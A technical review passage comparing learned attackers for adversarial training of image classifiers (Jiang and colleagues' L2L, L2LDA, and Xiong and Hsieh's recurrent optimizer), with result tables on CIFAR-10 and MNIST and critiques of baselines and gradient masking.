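Most of the generators of 2017 and 2018 received no current information about the classifier. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced PGD in adversarial training with a convolutional attacker that takes both the image and the classifier's current loss gradient as input. Unlike Lee and colleagues, who had also given their generator a gradient, they used a fixed perturbation budget and tested with up to 100 steps of PGD, which they call PGM. They first posted the paper in 2018 and replaced many of its experiments before the 2021 conference version.

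### Leader and follower

Jiang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a bilevel problem, in which the solution of one optimization problem feeds into another. A leader chooses the classifier's weights θ, and a follower responds with perturbed examples:

Leader: min over θ of E[ ℓ(f(x̃), ỹ) ], with (x̃, ỹ) drawn from P*

Follower: P* = the allowed distribution P that maximizes E[ q((x, y), (x̃, ỹ)) ]

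Here (x, y) is a clean image with its label, (x̃, ỹ) is the altered version, and P is a distribution over such pairs. The follower maximizes q, which may differ from the leader's loss ℓ. If q equals ℓ and the labels are unchanged, this is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. The general form also covers adversarial interpolation training, whose follower compares the internal features of two images and alters the labels as well. Jiang and colleagues also apply the framework to imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. In two simple control tasks, the framework prevented a sudden drop in performance late in training.

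Bilevel problems are hard in general. Even when everything in them is linear they are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. PGD settles for an approximate answer and looks for a separate perturbation for every training image. For CIFAR-10, that makes 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, numbers to choose. A learned attacker g with weights φ turns this into a search for one set of weights:

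max over φ of (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ + g(Aᵢ; φ)), yᵢ )

Aᵢ stands for whatever the attacker reads about image i and the classifier. Jiang and colleagues list the smaller search space as an advantage of the method. Comparing the sizes of the search spaces is a little unfair to PGD, because its 154 million numbers split into 50,000 independent problems that each need only a few steps. Shared weights help only if good perturbations for different images have enough in common for one network to produce them all.

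### A game that goes in circles

Since the follower's response is only approximate, the leader may update its weights in a bad direction. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a game of two numbers:

min over x of max over y of xy

At x = 0 and y = 0, neither player can gain by moving. Suppose that both players take small gradient steps of size η at the same time. Then x changes by −ηy and y changes by +ηx. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.0001, the pair travels around the circle x² + y² = 1 and never gets to the centre. (Strictly speaking, it spirals outward, since each update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². The radius grows by about 0.03% per lap, and a lap takes about 63,000 steps. With η = 0.1 it would grow by more than a third per lap.)

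The paper attributes the cycling to inexact solutions of the inner problem, which is right for this game. If y were limited to values between −1 and 1 and the follower solved its problem exactly, it would always choose y = sign(x), and the leader would move straight toward x = 0. But FGSM and PGD would also find that exact solution, because xy is linear in y. They also start a new search for every batch, whereas y carries over from one update to the next, as the weights of a learned attacker do. So the example shows a risk that applies more to learned attackers than to PGD.

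A small extension of the game suggests why reading the gradient might help. The gradient of xy with respect to y is x. Let the follower play y = φx and learn the multiplier φ, while the leader still treats y as fixed. The updates are then −ηφx for x and +ηx² for φ. With small steps from x = 1 and φ = 0, the pair (x, φ) follows the same circle for a quarter turn and stops at x = 0 and φ = 1, where y is also zero and the game is at equilibrium. The follower reads the leader's current position from the gradient, so it no longer has to remember where the leader was. A game of two numbers can't prove anything about deep networks, but the experiments below show a very large difference between attackers with and without the gradient.

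### Three attackers

The first attacker, Naive L2L, computes the perturbation δ = g(x) from the clean image x alone. Its input is the same as that of an Adversarial Transformation Network or AdvGAN's generator, but here the classifier trains alongside the attacker.

The second, Grad L2L, reads the image and the gradient of the loss at that image, stacked together as six colour channels instead of three:

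δ = g([x, ∇ₓℓ(x)])

Such a network could approximate FGSM by ignoring the image and applying a steep function to the gradient channels. It could also use information that FGSM discards, such as the gradient's size at a pixel or its values at neighbouring pixels. Jiang and colleagues conjectured that the attacker learns something about the curvature of the loss from a single gradient. Their evidence was weak: a few pictures in which PGD perturbations against the Grad-trained classifier looked similar to those against a PGD-trained one.

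The third, 2-Step L2L, applies the Grad network twice with the same weights:

δ₁ = g([x, ∇ₓℓ(x)])

δ₂ = Π( δ₁ + g([x + δ₁, ∇ₓℓ(x + δ₁)]) )

Jiang and colleagues call this a recurrent network of length two. They stopped at two steps because backpropagating through a longer chain would take too much computation. But the network has no hidden state, so the second application receives the perturbed image and a new gradient, with no record of the first gradient or the step it led to. PGD is recurrent in the same limited sense.

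All three attackers end in a scaled tanh:

δ = ε · tanh(z)

where z is the output of the last convolution. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, a single application can't exceed the perturbation budget and needs no clipping. Two applications can add up to 2ε, so the 2-Step attacker also needs the projection Π. If the first step takes a pixel to +ε, the second can bring it back to 0 at most. It can't reach −ε, as PGD could with enough steps.

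The paper's formula for the projection contains a misprint:

Π(δ) = sign(δ) · max(|δ|, ε)

With ε = 0.031, this would enlarge a change of 0.01 to 0.031 and leave a change of 0.05 alone, so it would set a minimum size for changes instead of a maximum. Replacing max with min leaves the change of 0.01 alone and shrinks the change of 0.05 to 0.031.

### Training both networks together

Training with the Grad attacker takes three forward passes per batch:

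1. The classifier processes the clean images, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. The attacker takes the images and these gradients and outputs the perturbations.
3. The classifier processes the perturbed images, which gives the loss that trains both networks.

As with the earlier generators, backpropagation carries the gradient of this loss through the classifier to the attacker. Training updates the classifier's weights to lower the loss and the attacker's weights to raise it. This resembles GAN training, and Jiang and colleagues borrowed some tricks from GAN research to keep it stable. After training they discard the attacker, which leaves an ordinary classifier.

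Backpropagation is more complicated for the 2-Step attacker because the second gradient depends on φ. The first step, which φ controls, determines where the attacker computes that gradient. An exact derivative with respect to φ would therefore include second derivatives of the classifier's loss, which Andrychowicz and colleagues left out when training their LSTM optimizer.

The classifier in the main experiments is WRN-34-10, a residual network with 34 layers, ten times the usual width and about 46 million weights. The attacker's layer table doesn't include a total, but the attacker has roughly 1.6 million weights if each residual block contains two 3×3 convolutions and a 1×1 shortcut. On the same assumption, one forward pass through the attacker still takes about a quarter as many multiplications as one through the classifier, because the attacker works at full resolution throughout and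 uses every weight at all 1,024 pixel positions.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the accuracy of the trained classifiers with ε = 0.031, just under 8/255. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed the CW attack to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the true class. PGD in these tests raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers.

| Classifier trained with | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW | Seconds per epoch |
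|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.22% | 0.00% | – | 0.00% | 107 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – | 1,311 |
| Naive L2L | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | 0% | 294 |
| Grad L2L | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.5% | 618 |
| 2-Step L2L | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% | 805 |

Training against the Naive attacker left the classifier just as easy to fool as the undefended one and almost as accurate on clean images. Apparently it learned to resist the perturbations that this attacker could make, but the attacker never found the ones that PGD finds. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to the attacker's lack of interaction with the classifier. The two interact through training, but not when the attacker perturbs an image.

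Adding the gradient raised robust accuracy from 0.01% to 51.17%, far more than any other change to the attacker. The second step added 3.15 percentage points under 20-step PGD and 4.40 under 100-step PGD, while clean accuracy fell by about half a point. Going from 20 to 100 PGD steps in the test lowered the Grad classifier's robust accuracy by 3.45 points, so the 20-step attack had missed some adversarial examples that PGD could find.

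The comparison with ordinary PGD training is less certain. Jiang and colleagues took the 47.04% from Mądry and colleagues and did not retrain that network. Mądry and colleagues' own table has 45.8% under 20 steps, while the exact pair of 87.30% and 47.04% appears in Zhang and colleagues' TRADES paper, for the min-max objective. Either way, the gains of about four and seven points compare networks from different training runs, so the learning rate schedule, the length of training or the details of the test could account for some of the difference. But Jiang and colleagues' poster gives the worst of five runs for its results, so a lucky run doesn't explain the gains.

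The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under attack was 23.75% with PGD training, 28.67% with Grad and 31.03% with 2-Step. Under CW, it was 25.95%, 29.65% and 32.28%, respectively. Clean accuracy was between 61% and 63% for all three.

Training was also faster with the learned attackers. An epoch, meaning one pass over the training images, took 47% as long with Grad as with PGD, and 61% as long with 2-Step. Most of the saving comes from computing fewer gradients. Grad training needs about two classifier passes per batch, one to measure the gradient and one to train on the perturbed images. These alone would take roughly 213 seconds per epoch, but the measured time was 618 seconds, so the attacker's own passes, its training and other overhead took longer than the classifier passes.

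### The experiments of the early version

Xiong and Hsieh, who built the recurrent optimizer that came next, wrote that the earlier convolutional generator maps clean images to perturbations in one deterministic step. They also thought it too large and unable to follow an update rule over many steps. Their description fits the Naive attacker. Grad also takes a single step, but it takes the gradient as input, and 2-Step uses a second gradient. An early version of Jiang and colleagues' paper, with no reference newer than 2018, already contains results for all three attackers. All three are deterministic, since none begins from a random point.

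The early experiments are useful because Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD baselines themselves, with several step counts. They used a slim attacker and a wide one, an ε of 0.03, and averages over five runs. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Classifier trained with | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | CW | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.44% | 2.90% | 0.18% | 104 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 86.04% | 39.42% | 45.58% | 172 |
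| PGD, 10 steps | 85.92% | 40.69% | 50.62% | 411 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 85.80% | 45.26% | 50.62% | 751 |
| Grad, slim | 85.31% | 53.42% | 42.72% | 126 |
| Grad, wide | 86.92% | 47.90% | 53.15% | 190 |
| 2-Step, slim | 75.36% | 46.42% | 40.82% | 207 |
| 2-Step, wide | 71.65% | 51.47% | 49.92% | 308 |

Each additional PGD step lengthened an epoch by about 34 seconds. At that rate, training with the wide Grad attacker took as long as PGD training with three or four steps, and the wide 2-Step attacker as long as PGD with seven. Seven steps is the number that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Against that standard, the wide 2-Step attacker saved no time at all in this setting, although Grad still did. (The attacker's share of the computation would be smaller with a larger classifier.)

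Judged on accuracy, the wide Grad attacker was the best choice. It beat the 20-step PGD baseline under both attacks, kept more clean accuracy and trained in a quarter of the time. The wide 2-Step attacker gave more robustness against PGD, but its classifier got 28% of clean images wrong. By the final version this loss had disappeared, and Grad and 2-Step had almost the same clean accuracy.

Even here, the training differed between methods. All started from an ordinary pretrained classifier. With the learned attackers, Jiang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and then 10 at 0.01. With FGSM and PGD, they used 0.01 throughout because they found that changing the rate hurt these methods. They also trained these baselines on clean images as well as perturbed ones; without the clean images, accuracy on unperturbed test images dropped significantly. The extra clean training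 may have reduced the baselines' robustness. The paper's CIFAR-10 experiments therefore don't isolate the effect of the attacker in either version, because one version copies its baseline results and the other trains its baselines differently from the learned attackers.

### Instability and the slim attacker

Jiang and colleagues report that training is severely unstable when the learned attacker does not receive the gradient as input, as in the case of the Naive attacker. They also had trouble with the slim attacker, which halves the image's height and width inside the network and enlarges the result near the end.

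By the same estimate as before, the slim attacker has about 1.4 million weights, so it is hardly smaller than the final full-resolution one. It saves computation because its middle layers work on a quarter as many positions. An epoch took 480 seconds, compared with 620 for the full-resolution attacker. (The poster shows the slim attacker's layers next to the main results, but the 618 seconds it gives for Grad fits the full-resolution attacker.)

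The gradient's sign often changes from one pixel to the next, and a network that shrinks its input can lose these changes. A skip connection partly fixed this by passing the original image and gradient directly to the last layer, where the attacker can combine them with the middle layers' output. This stabilized training, but Jiang and colleagues still judged the robustness to be worse than with the full-resolution attacker.

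In the final version, a classifier trained with the slim Grad attacker scores 53.02% under 20-step PGD, higher than the 51.17% for one trained with the full-resolution attacker. Under CW, however, the classifier trained with the slim attacker scores only 42.72%, while the other scores 53.5%.

A ten-point drop from PGD to CW suggests gradient masking, meaning that the gradients mislead an attack although adversarial examples still exist. CW and PGD follow different losses, so a classifier can make the cross-entropy gradient uninformative even though inputs can still be perturbed into a wrong class. The drop is more striking when compared with the three PGD-trained classifiers in the early version, on which CW was five to ten points weaker than ten-step PGD. CW was stronger than ten-step PGD on both classifiers trained with slim attackers.

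The result varied between runs. For the slim Grad attacker, the standard deviation over five runs was 5.68 points under CW, compared with 1.07 under PGD. Some runs may have produced much more masking than others. Even if masking occurs only in some runs, anyone who tests those classifiers only with PGD will overestimate their robustness.

The early version had a more extreme case on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, with ε = 0.05. The classifier trained with the wide Grad attacker scored 35.63% under ten-step PGD, higher than the 31.98% of a classifier trained with ten-step PGD. But it scored only 4.43% under CW, where the PGD-trained classifier scored 31.70%. The classifiers trained with the 2-Step attackers scored 24.98% and 27.98% under CW, still below the PGD baseline.

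Jiang and colleagues noticed something similar themselves. Discussing a picture of the digit 5 that only the Grad-trained classifier still recognized under PGD, they wrote that the classifier had learned to defend itself by "making the gradient less informative". In the final version, which reports on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they argue that the method does not rely on masked gradients, checking it against a list of warning signs compiled by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. PGD became stronger with more steps, as it should, and fooled the classifier on every image once the perturbation was large enough. Random search was weaker than gradient attacks.

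Transfer attacks were also weaker than white-box ones. The strongest left a classifier trained with the slim Grad attacker at 69.95% accuracy, well above its white-box score. But the transfer results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A classifier trained with the slim 2-Step attacker scored 87.10% on PGD examples made on an undefended network, while elsewhere the paper reports 75.36% on clean images for a classifier trained the same way. An attack should not raise accuracy by twelve points, so the two tables probably describe different trained networks.

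The large gap did not reappear on CIFAR-10 with the full-resolution attackers of the final version. Both classifiers scored higher under CW than under 20-step PGD. This is somewhat reassuring, but CW had been weaker than PGD on every PGD-trained CIFAR-10 baseline in the early version. If CW was run the same way again, it could have missed a smaller amount of masking.

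## A recursive, random generator: L2LDA

Jiang and colleagues applied their attacker at most twice, and it always produced the same perturbation for a given image and classifier. The generator in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) runs ten times in a row, each time on the image it has just perturbed. It also takes random noise as input, so it can perturb one image in many ways. The system is known as L2LDA, after its code repository.

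The changes address two criticisms of earlier generators, that they make a perturbation in one shot and that they are deterministic. Both criticisms were fair for most of the generators that researchers had tried in adversarial training, though Jiang and colleagues' 2-Step attacker wasn't one-shot. *NAG* (2017), short for "network for adversary generation", had already described a generator that turns random vectors into perturbations, with a loss term that rewards variety, but it was meant for attack rather than defence. Baluja and Fischer had guessed that variety might be a key to better adversarial training, and proposed to get it from a set of generators with randomly chosen target classes.

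### Ten steps instead of one

A one-shot generator computes the whole perturbation from information available at the clean image, so it shares FGSM's weakness on curved losses. Applying the generator again with a new gradient can correct the perturbation.

Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, list the generator's inputs as the image, the gradient and random noise. Together with the settings in Jang and colleagues' public code, this suggests an attack of roughly the following form:

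x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + (ε/4) · G(xₜ, ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y), z; φ) ), for t = 0 to 9

G is a convolutional network with weights φ (Xiong and Hsieh count 500,944), z is the noise, and Π clips each pixel back into the budget. Replacing G with the sign of the gradient would turn this into ten-step PGD.

The factor ε/4 is inferred from the code, which sets the step size to 0.25 for both MNIST (ε = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255). An absolute step of 0.25 would be about eight times the CIFAR-10 budget, so the value makes sense only as a fraction of ε. Xiong and Hsieh also used steps of ε/4 for PGD and credited the choice to Jang and colleagues.

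If the output of G lies between −1 and 1, ten such steps can move a pixel by up to 2.5ε. Eight are enough to move it from one edge of its allowed range to the other, so L2LDA can fully reverse a bad start. The 2-Step attacker could only return a pixel to its original value.

L2LDA computes ten gradients per attack and also runs its generator, so it can't be faster than ten-step PGD. Any benefit has to come from better adversarial examples.

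### Noise, and a reward for using it

The noise z is a vector of eight random numbers. Adding it to the input does not by itself produce variety, because training the generator only to raise the loss does not reward variety. If one perturbation of an image gives a loss of 2.0 and another gives 1.6, a generator that alternates between them averages 1.8, so it does better by always choosing the first. For a fixed classifier, the average loss over any set of perturbations is at most the highest loss in the set, so a random attack can never beat a perfect deterministic one.

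GAN researchers knew of a similar problem, called mode collapse, in which a generator that should produce many different images for one input keeps producing the same one. *Diversity-sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) countered it with an extra term that rewards outputs that change with the noise. All four inventors of L2LDA were among its co-authors, and in their L2LDA code they named the weight of the diversity term "dsgan_lambda", evidently after that paper.

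Mao, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis*, proposed a closely related term. The generator maximizes the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between the noise vectors that produced them. If the generator ignores the noise, the two outputs are identical and the ratio is zero. Dividing by the noise distance allows nearly equal noise vectors to give nearly equal outputs, while discouraging very different ones from doing so.

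With a term of this kind, the generator's objective is, in outline,

max over φ of E[ L(θ, x + δ(z), y) ] + λ · E[ ‖δ(z₁) − δ(z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖ ]

where δ(z) is the perturbation that results from noise z, and z₁ and z₂ are two separate draws for the same image. The classifier's weights θ are trained to lower the first expectation. The weight λ sets how much attack strength the generator may give up for variety.

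Jang and colleagues set λ to 0.02 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. Much of the difference between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 values may come from the scale of the perturbations. The MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, so the distances between perturbations can be nearly ten times as large too.

*NAG* measures variety differently. Its loss pushes apart the features that a chosen layer of the classifier computes for one image under two different perturbations. This has an advantage over pixel distance, which would count two perturbations as diverse if they differed in thousands of pixels, even if they misled the classifier in the same way.

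### Why variety might help a defence

If randomness can't beat a perfect attack, it can help only because the attack is imperfect or because of how the classifier responds during training. To illustrate the second effect, suppose that only two perturbations of an image, a and b, do any harm, and that the classifier has limited capacity to resist them. It uses a share c of that capacity against a and the rest against b, so its loss is (1 − c)² under a and c² under b.

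If the generator always produces a, the classifier does best with c = 1, which gives zero loss in training but a loss of 1 under b, the highest possible. If the generator produces a and b equally often, the average loss is lowest at c = 1/2, where the loss is 1/4 under either perturbation. A loss of 1/4 is also the lowest possible worst-case loss.

Hamm and Mehra's retrained classifier, which resisted the old FGSM images but not new ones, was a real case of the first kind.

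An attacker that adapts immediately would reach the same result without any randomness. As soon as c passed 1/2, it would switch to b, and the classifier would have to reverse direction. PGD comes close to this, but a learned generator adapts more slowly, so the classifier can move a long way towards c = 1 before the attack changes. L2LDA's generator takes the current gradient as input, so it should lag less than one that sees only the image, but variety in its attacks gives some extra protection.

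Others have argued that even PGD lacks variety. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) write in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* that a single attack algorithm may not explore the space of perturbations well enough, which would leave a classifier vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. Baytaş and Deb add that PGD, despite its random starting points, tends to push images in similar directions and to the boundary of the perturbation budget.

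### Training and reported results

On MNIST, Jang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small early convolutional network, from scratch together with the generator. On CIFAR-10, they started with an ordinary pretrained ResNet-20 classifier. In both cases, they trained the generator by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01.

According to their instructions, they stopped training early based on test performance. They therefore used the same test images to select the classifier and to evaluate it, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new images.

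The code also shows that Jang and colleagues trained the generator for up to 48,000 more steps, with the classifier's weights fixed, before using it to attack a finished classifier. PGD needs no training. So a generator that takes the gradient as input still depends to some extent on the classifier it was trained against.

Jang and colleagues concluded that classifiers trained with L2LDA were more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under a variety of white-box and transfer attacks. Baytaş and Deb collected the published CIFAR-10 figures for L2LDA and its competitors, all with a budget of about 8/255:

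| Trained with | Classifier | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Wide ResNet | 87.25% | 62.64% | 47.33% | 45.29% | 46.54% |
| 2-Step L2L | Wide ResNet | 85.35% | – | – | 52.12% | 57.07% |
| L2LDA | ResNet-20 | 78.91% | 45.77% | 39.69% | 38.39% | 37.75% |

On these numbers, L2LDA is the worst of the three by a wide margin. Yet Baytaş and Deb also write that it improved on Jiang and colleagues' method, and Xiong and Hsieh call it the best of the earlier learned generators. Differences between the classifiers probably explain most of the contradiction. A standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, while the network Jiang and colleagues used has 46 million. L2LDA's generator was almost twice as large as the classifier it attacked. A Wide ResNet that Xiong and Hsieh trained with L2LDA scored 44.35% under 100-step PGD, six points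 more than the ResNet-20.

The table therefore can't be used to rank the training methods, but it is more useful for checking whether the L2LDA classifier's robustness is real. Going from 10 to 100 steps of PGD lowers its accuracy by only 1.3 points, and CW lowers it by less than one point more. Some of the classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained lost ten points or more between PGD and CW, which suggested gradient masking, but the L2LDA classifier shows no such gap.

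Xiong and Hsieh compared L2LDA with PGD training on equal terms, running the public code on one MNIST classifier and two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each time, the network trained with L2LDA had a lower worst-case score than the one trained with PGD.

### Recursion or randomness?

L2LDA differs from the Grad attacker in both recursion and randomness, so comparing them can't show which one matters. Other experiments come closer to varying only one of these.

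The best evidence for recursion still comes from Jiang and colleagues. Their second step raised accuracy under 100-step PGD by 4.40 points without any noise. Eight further steps may not add much, since each new step has less left to correct.

Dong and colleagues compared a generator that learns a single perturbation per image with two random versions that learn a distribution of perturbations. All three used the same classifier design and generator network on CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained with the random versions were more robust in most of the white-box tests, with nearly the same accuracy on clean images (87.82% and 88.00%, compared with 88.15%).

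The single-perturbation generator was meant to represent Jiang and colleagues' method, but Dong and colleagues had no access to the original code. They could not reproduce the published results with the published settings, so they used their own settings. The experiment therefore supports learning a distribution rather than a single perturbation, but it provides little evidence about Jiang and colleagues' system, except that its results were hard to reproduce.

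Baytaş and Deb worried that a generator conditioned on an image or its gradient would settle on one subtle perturbation around that image. Their generator therefore takes only 640 random numbers as input and turns them into a perturbation in one pass. It learns to push the classifier's internal features for perturbed images as far as possible from those for clean images, while the classifier learns to keep the two close together.

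They also clipped the output to keep it within the budget, instead of using the scaled tanh found in many generators. In their experience, the tanh pushed most pixel changes to the maximum in one direction or the other, which reduced variety.

The L2LDA-trained CIFAR-10 classifier got 94.17% of clean images right and 65.24% under ten-step PGD, far more than a PGD-trained network. But the advantage shrank under stronger attacks. The classifier scored 48.62% under 100-step PGD and only 27.54% under a 100-step CW attack, where the PGD-trained network scored 46.54%. When an AdvGAN generator was trained against each classifier, the L2LDA-trained one fell to 72.44% accuracy and the PGD-trained one to 84.98%.

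That last result counts against the argument from variety, because variety is supposed to provide resistance to unfamiliar attacks. But the extra feature-matching term in the classifier's loss, rather than the generator, may be partly responsible. Random perturbations made without any gradient are still no substitute for strong ones, and L2LDA's combination of noise with a current gradient looks more promising.

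One-shot, deterministic generators do not always fail. Baytaş and Deb cite a system by Wang and Yu whose generator reads only the image, but whose classifier is trained with a gradient penalty for stability. The classifier reached 91.08% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 44.28% under ten-step PGD, above L2LDA's published 39.69%. The classifiers may again differ in size, and ten-step PGD is a fairly mild test. Still, Jiang and colleagues' image-only attacker had produced a classifier with almost no robustness, so how the classifier is trained seems to matter as well as the design of the attack.

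### What passes from one step to the next

Like the 2-Step attacker, L2LDA is recurrent only in the loose sense that it applies one network repeatedly. According to Baytaş and Deb, its generator receives the current image, the current gradient and noise, but no hidden state. The perturbed image contains the sum of all the steps so far, but not their order or the gradients that led to them. If the same noise draw is used for all ten steps, it can influence the direction of the whole attack, but it is fixed before the attack begins and so contains no information about what happens during it.

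However, Xiong and Hsieh write that the hidden state of their own optimizer contains richer information, "like the trajectory of loss gradients" mentioned by Jang and colleagues. This could mean that L2LDA's generator receives earlier gradients as well as the current one, which would give it a simple hand-made memory. It could also mean only that the generator receives the trajectory one gradient per step. The second reading is more likely, because Xiong and Hsieh also criticize convolutional generators for failing to capture long-term dependencies.

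The one-pixel loss d − 3d² from the toy problem shows how memory would help an optimizer. The loss has slope 1 at d = 0 and 0.4 at d = 0.1. An optimizer that stores the first slope and the length of its step can calculate that the slope falls by 6 per unit of distance. A further step of 0.4/6 ≈ 0.067 therefore reaches the maximum at d = 1/6. An optimizer without memory has only the current slope of 0.4, which doesn't determine how far away the maximum is.

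L2LDA's generator can partly make up for this. Its weights can store how quickly the gradient typically changes for the classifier it trains against, and each new gradient lets it correct an earlier error. It also uses neighbouring pixels and the content of the image, which a coordinate-wise optimizer doesn't. But when the loss around a particular image curves more or less than usual, the generator has no direct way to detect this from its own previous steps.

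## The recurrent optimizer of Xiong and Hsieh: why and how

At the 2020 European Conference on Computer Vision, Xiong and Hsieh presented an optimizer for the inner maximization that keeps a record of earlier gradients. It is a recurrent network with only 120 weights, which runs separately on every pixel value of an image and keeps a small hidden state for each. They justify it by arguing that PGD leaves enough room for improvement to be worth replacing, and that a convolutional network is a poor replacement.

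### A test with better step sizes

PGD normally uses the same step size from start to finish. To find out whether this matters, Xiong and Hsieh trained one MNIST classifier with ten-step PGD and another with a version that chooses each step size by backtracking line search, a standard technique in optimization. The search starts with a large candidate α and halves it until

L(x′ + αp) ≥ L(x′) + c · α · pᵀp

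Here x′ is the current perturbed image, p is the loss gradient at that point, and c is 0.0001. If the loss were linear, the step would raise it by α · pᵀp, so the condition requires at least one ten-thousandth of that gain. This rules out steps that overshoot so far that the loss falls or barely rises.

The one-pixel loss d − 3d² from the toy problem, which has its maximum at d = 1/6, shows how this works. If the search always tries a step size of 0.4 first, then from d = 0, where the slope is 1, it would reach d = 0.4 and the loss would fall from 0 to −0.08. The search therefore halves the step size and moves to d = 0.2. The next two steps also need one halving each, and they reach 0.16 and 0.168. PGD with steps of 0.1 kept alternating between 0.1 and 0.2.

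The table gives the accuracy of the two MNIST classifiers.

| Classifier trained with | Clean images | PGD | PGD with line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.43% | 87.33% | 86.09% |
| PGD with line search | 96.70% | 88.71% | 88.00% |

Line search made the attack stronger, and training on the stronger attack made the classifier more robust. Under ordinary PGD, robust accuracy rose from 87.33% to 88.71%, and clean accuracy did not fall.

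This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin. The gain is small, and the baseline looks weak, since a PGD-trained MNIST classifier in Xiong and Hsieh's main experiments kept 94.89% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Step size also may not explain the whole gain. Under the printed condition, the line search follows the gradient itself, while PGD follows its sign. If the experiment did the same, line search changed the direction of the steps as well as their length.

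Line search is too slow for routine use in adversarial training because every rejected step size requires another forward pass through the classifier. Xiong and Hsieh therefore wanted a network that would choose good steps without trial and error. A network can also choose a different step for each pixel, whereas line search picks one step size for the whole image.

### The case against convolutional generators

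Xiong and Hsieh thought that the convolutional generators of Jiang and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues were hard to train because they had so many weights, especially when the classifier was training at the same time. They also thought that these generators could not capture long-term dependencies, the ways a good step depends on what happened several steps before.

The earlier experiments only partly support the objection about training. Jiang and colleagues reported severe instability, but mainly for the attacker that received no gradient. Their Grad attacker had about as many weights and trained well enough to produce a robust classifier, so the number of weights alone doesn't decide whether joint training works.

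The objection about long-term dependencies also needs some care, because L2LDA and the 2-Step attacker of Jiang and colleagues were already recurrent, with a whole convolutional network as the cell, the part that repeats at every step. That cell is large and takes the whole image as input but has no memory, while Xiong and Hsieh's cell is tiny, takes one pixel's gradient as input and has a memory.

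| | 2-Step L2L | L2LDA | Recurrent optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 1.6 million | 500,944 | 120 |
| Steps | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Input at each step | Whole image and gradient | Whole image, gradient and noise | Gradient at one pixel value |
| Hidden state | None | None | Ten numbers per pixel value |

The cell has 120 weights, so backpropagation through the cell itself takes negligible computation. This makes ten steps practical, whereas Jiang and colleagues stopped at two.

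The drawback of the small cell is that it has no direct access to neighbouring pixels. Xiong and Hsieh changed the cell's size, field of view and memory at once. They report no run with the memory switched off, and none with a convolutional cell that has a hidden state, so we can't tell from their results how much of any improvement comes from memory.

### A small network for every pixel value

At step t, the optimizer m receives the gradient gₜ of the loss at the current image and the hidden state hₜ. It outputs an update δₜ and a new hidden state:

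(δₜ, hₜ₊₁) = m(gₜ, hₜ; φ)

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( x′ₜ + δₜ )

As before, Π clips every pixel back into the perturbation budget. For a single pixel value, the network computes

hₜ₊₁ = tanh( U gₜ + W hₜ )

δₜ = tanh( V hₜ )

The gradient gₜ is now one number, and the hidden state is a list of ten. U is a column of ten weights that feeds the gradient into the hidden state. W is a 10 × 10 table of weights that carries the old hidden state into the new one, and V is a row of ten weights that turns the hidden state into an update. That makes 10 + 100 + 10 = 120 weights.

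The design follows the coordinate-wise optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues, but replaces its two-layer LSTM, which has about 5,000 weights, with a one-layer recurrent network without gates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the optimizer keeps 10 hidden numbers for each, or 30,720 per image. One optimizer step takes about 370,000 multiplications, compared with about 300 million for a forward pass through VGG-16, a convolutional classifier that Xiong and Hsieh used on CIFAR-10.

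Sharing one set of optimizer weights among all coordinates doesn't always work. When Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with both convolutional and fully connected layers, they needed a separate LSTM for each kind of layer. Pixels are probably more alike than weights from different kinds of layers, so sharing is a safer choice for attacks.

The printed equations have an oddity. They compute δₜ from the old hidden state hₜ, which starts at zero, so the first update is always zero. Every later update then relies on a gradient that is one step out of date. On the toy problem, with the weights used in the next example, the first four points would be 0, 0.138, 0.276 and 0.3, which is the edge of the box. This is probably a slip in the indexing, because a recurrent network normally computes its output from the new hidden state. The toy runs that follow use that order:

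δₜ = tanh( V hₜ₊₁ )

The equations also have no step size. A single update can be almost as large as 1, while the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.031. The network has to learn the right scale for its steps through its weights, and the clip corrects whatever is too large.

Even a network this small can express quite different update rules, and training determines which one it uses. If U is very large, the hidden state depends only on the sign of the gradient, and with W = 0 the optimizer behaves like PGD with a step size of tanh(V). If U is small, the steps are nearly proportional to the gradient. Two hidden units are enough to store both the previous and current signs, which allows larger steps while the signs agree and smaller ones after a reversal.

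### Memory in the toy problem

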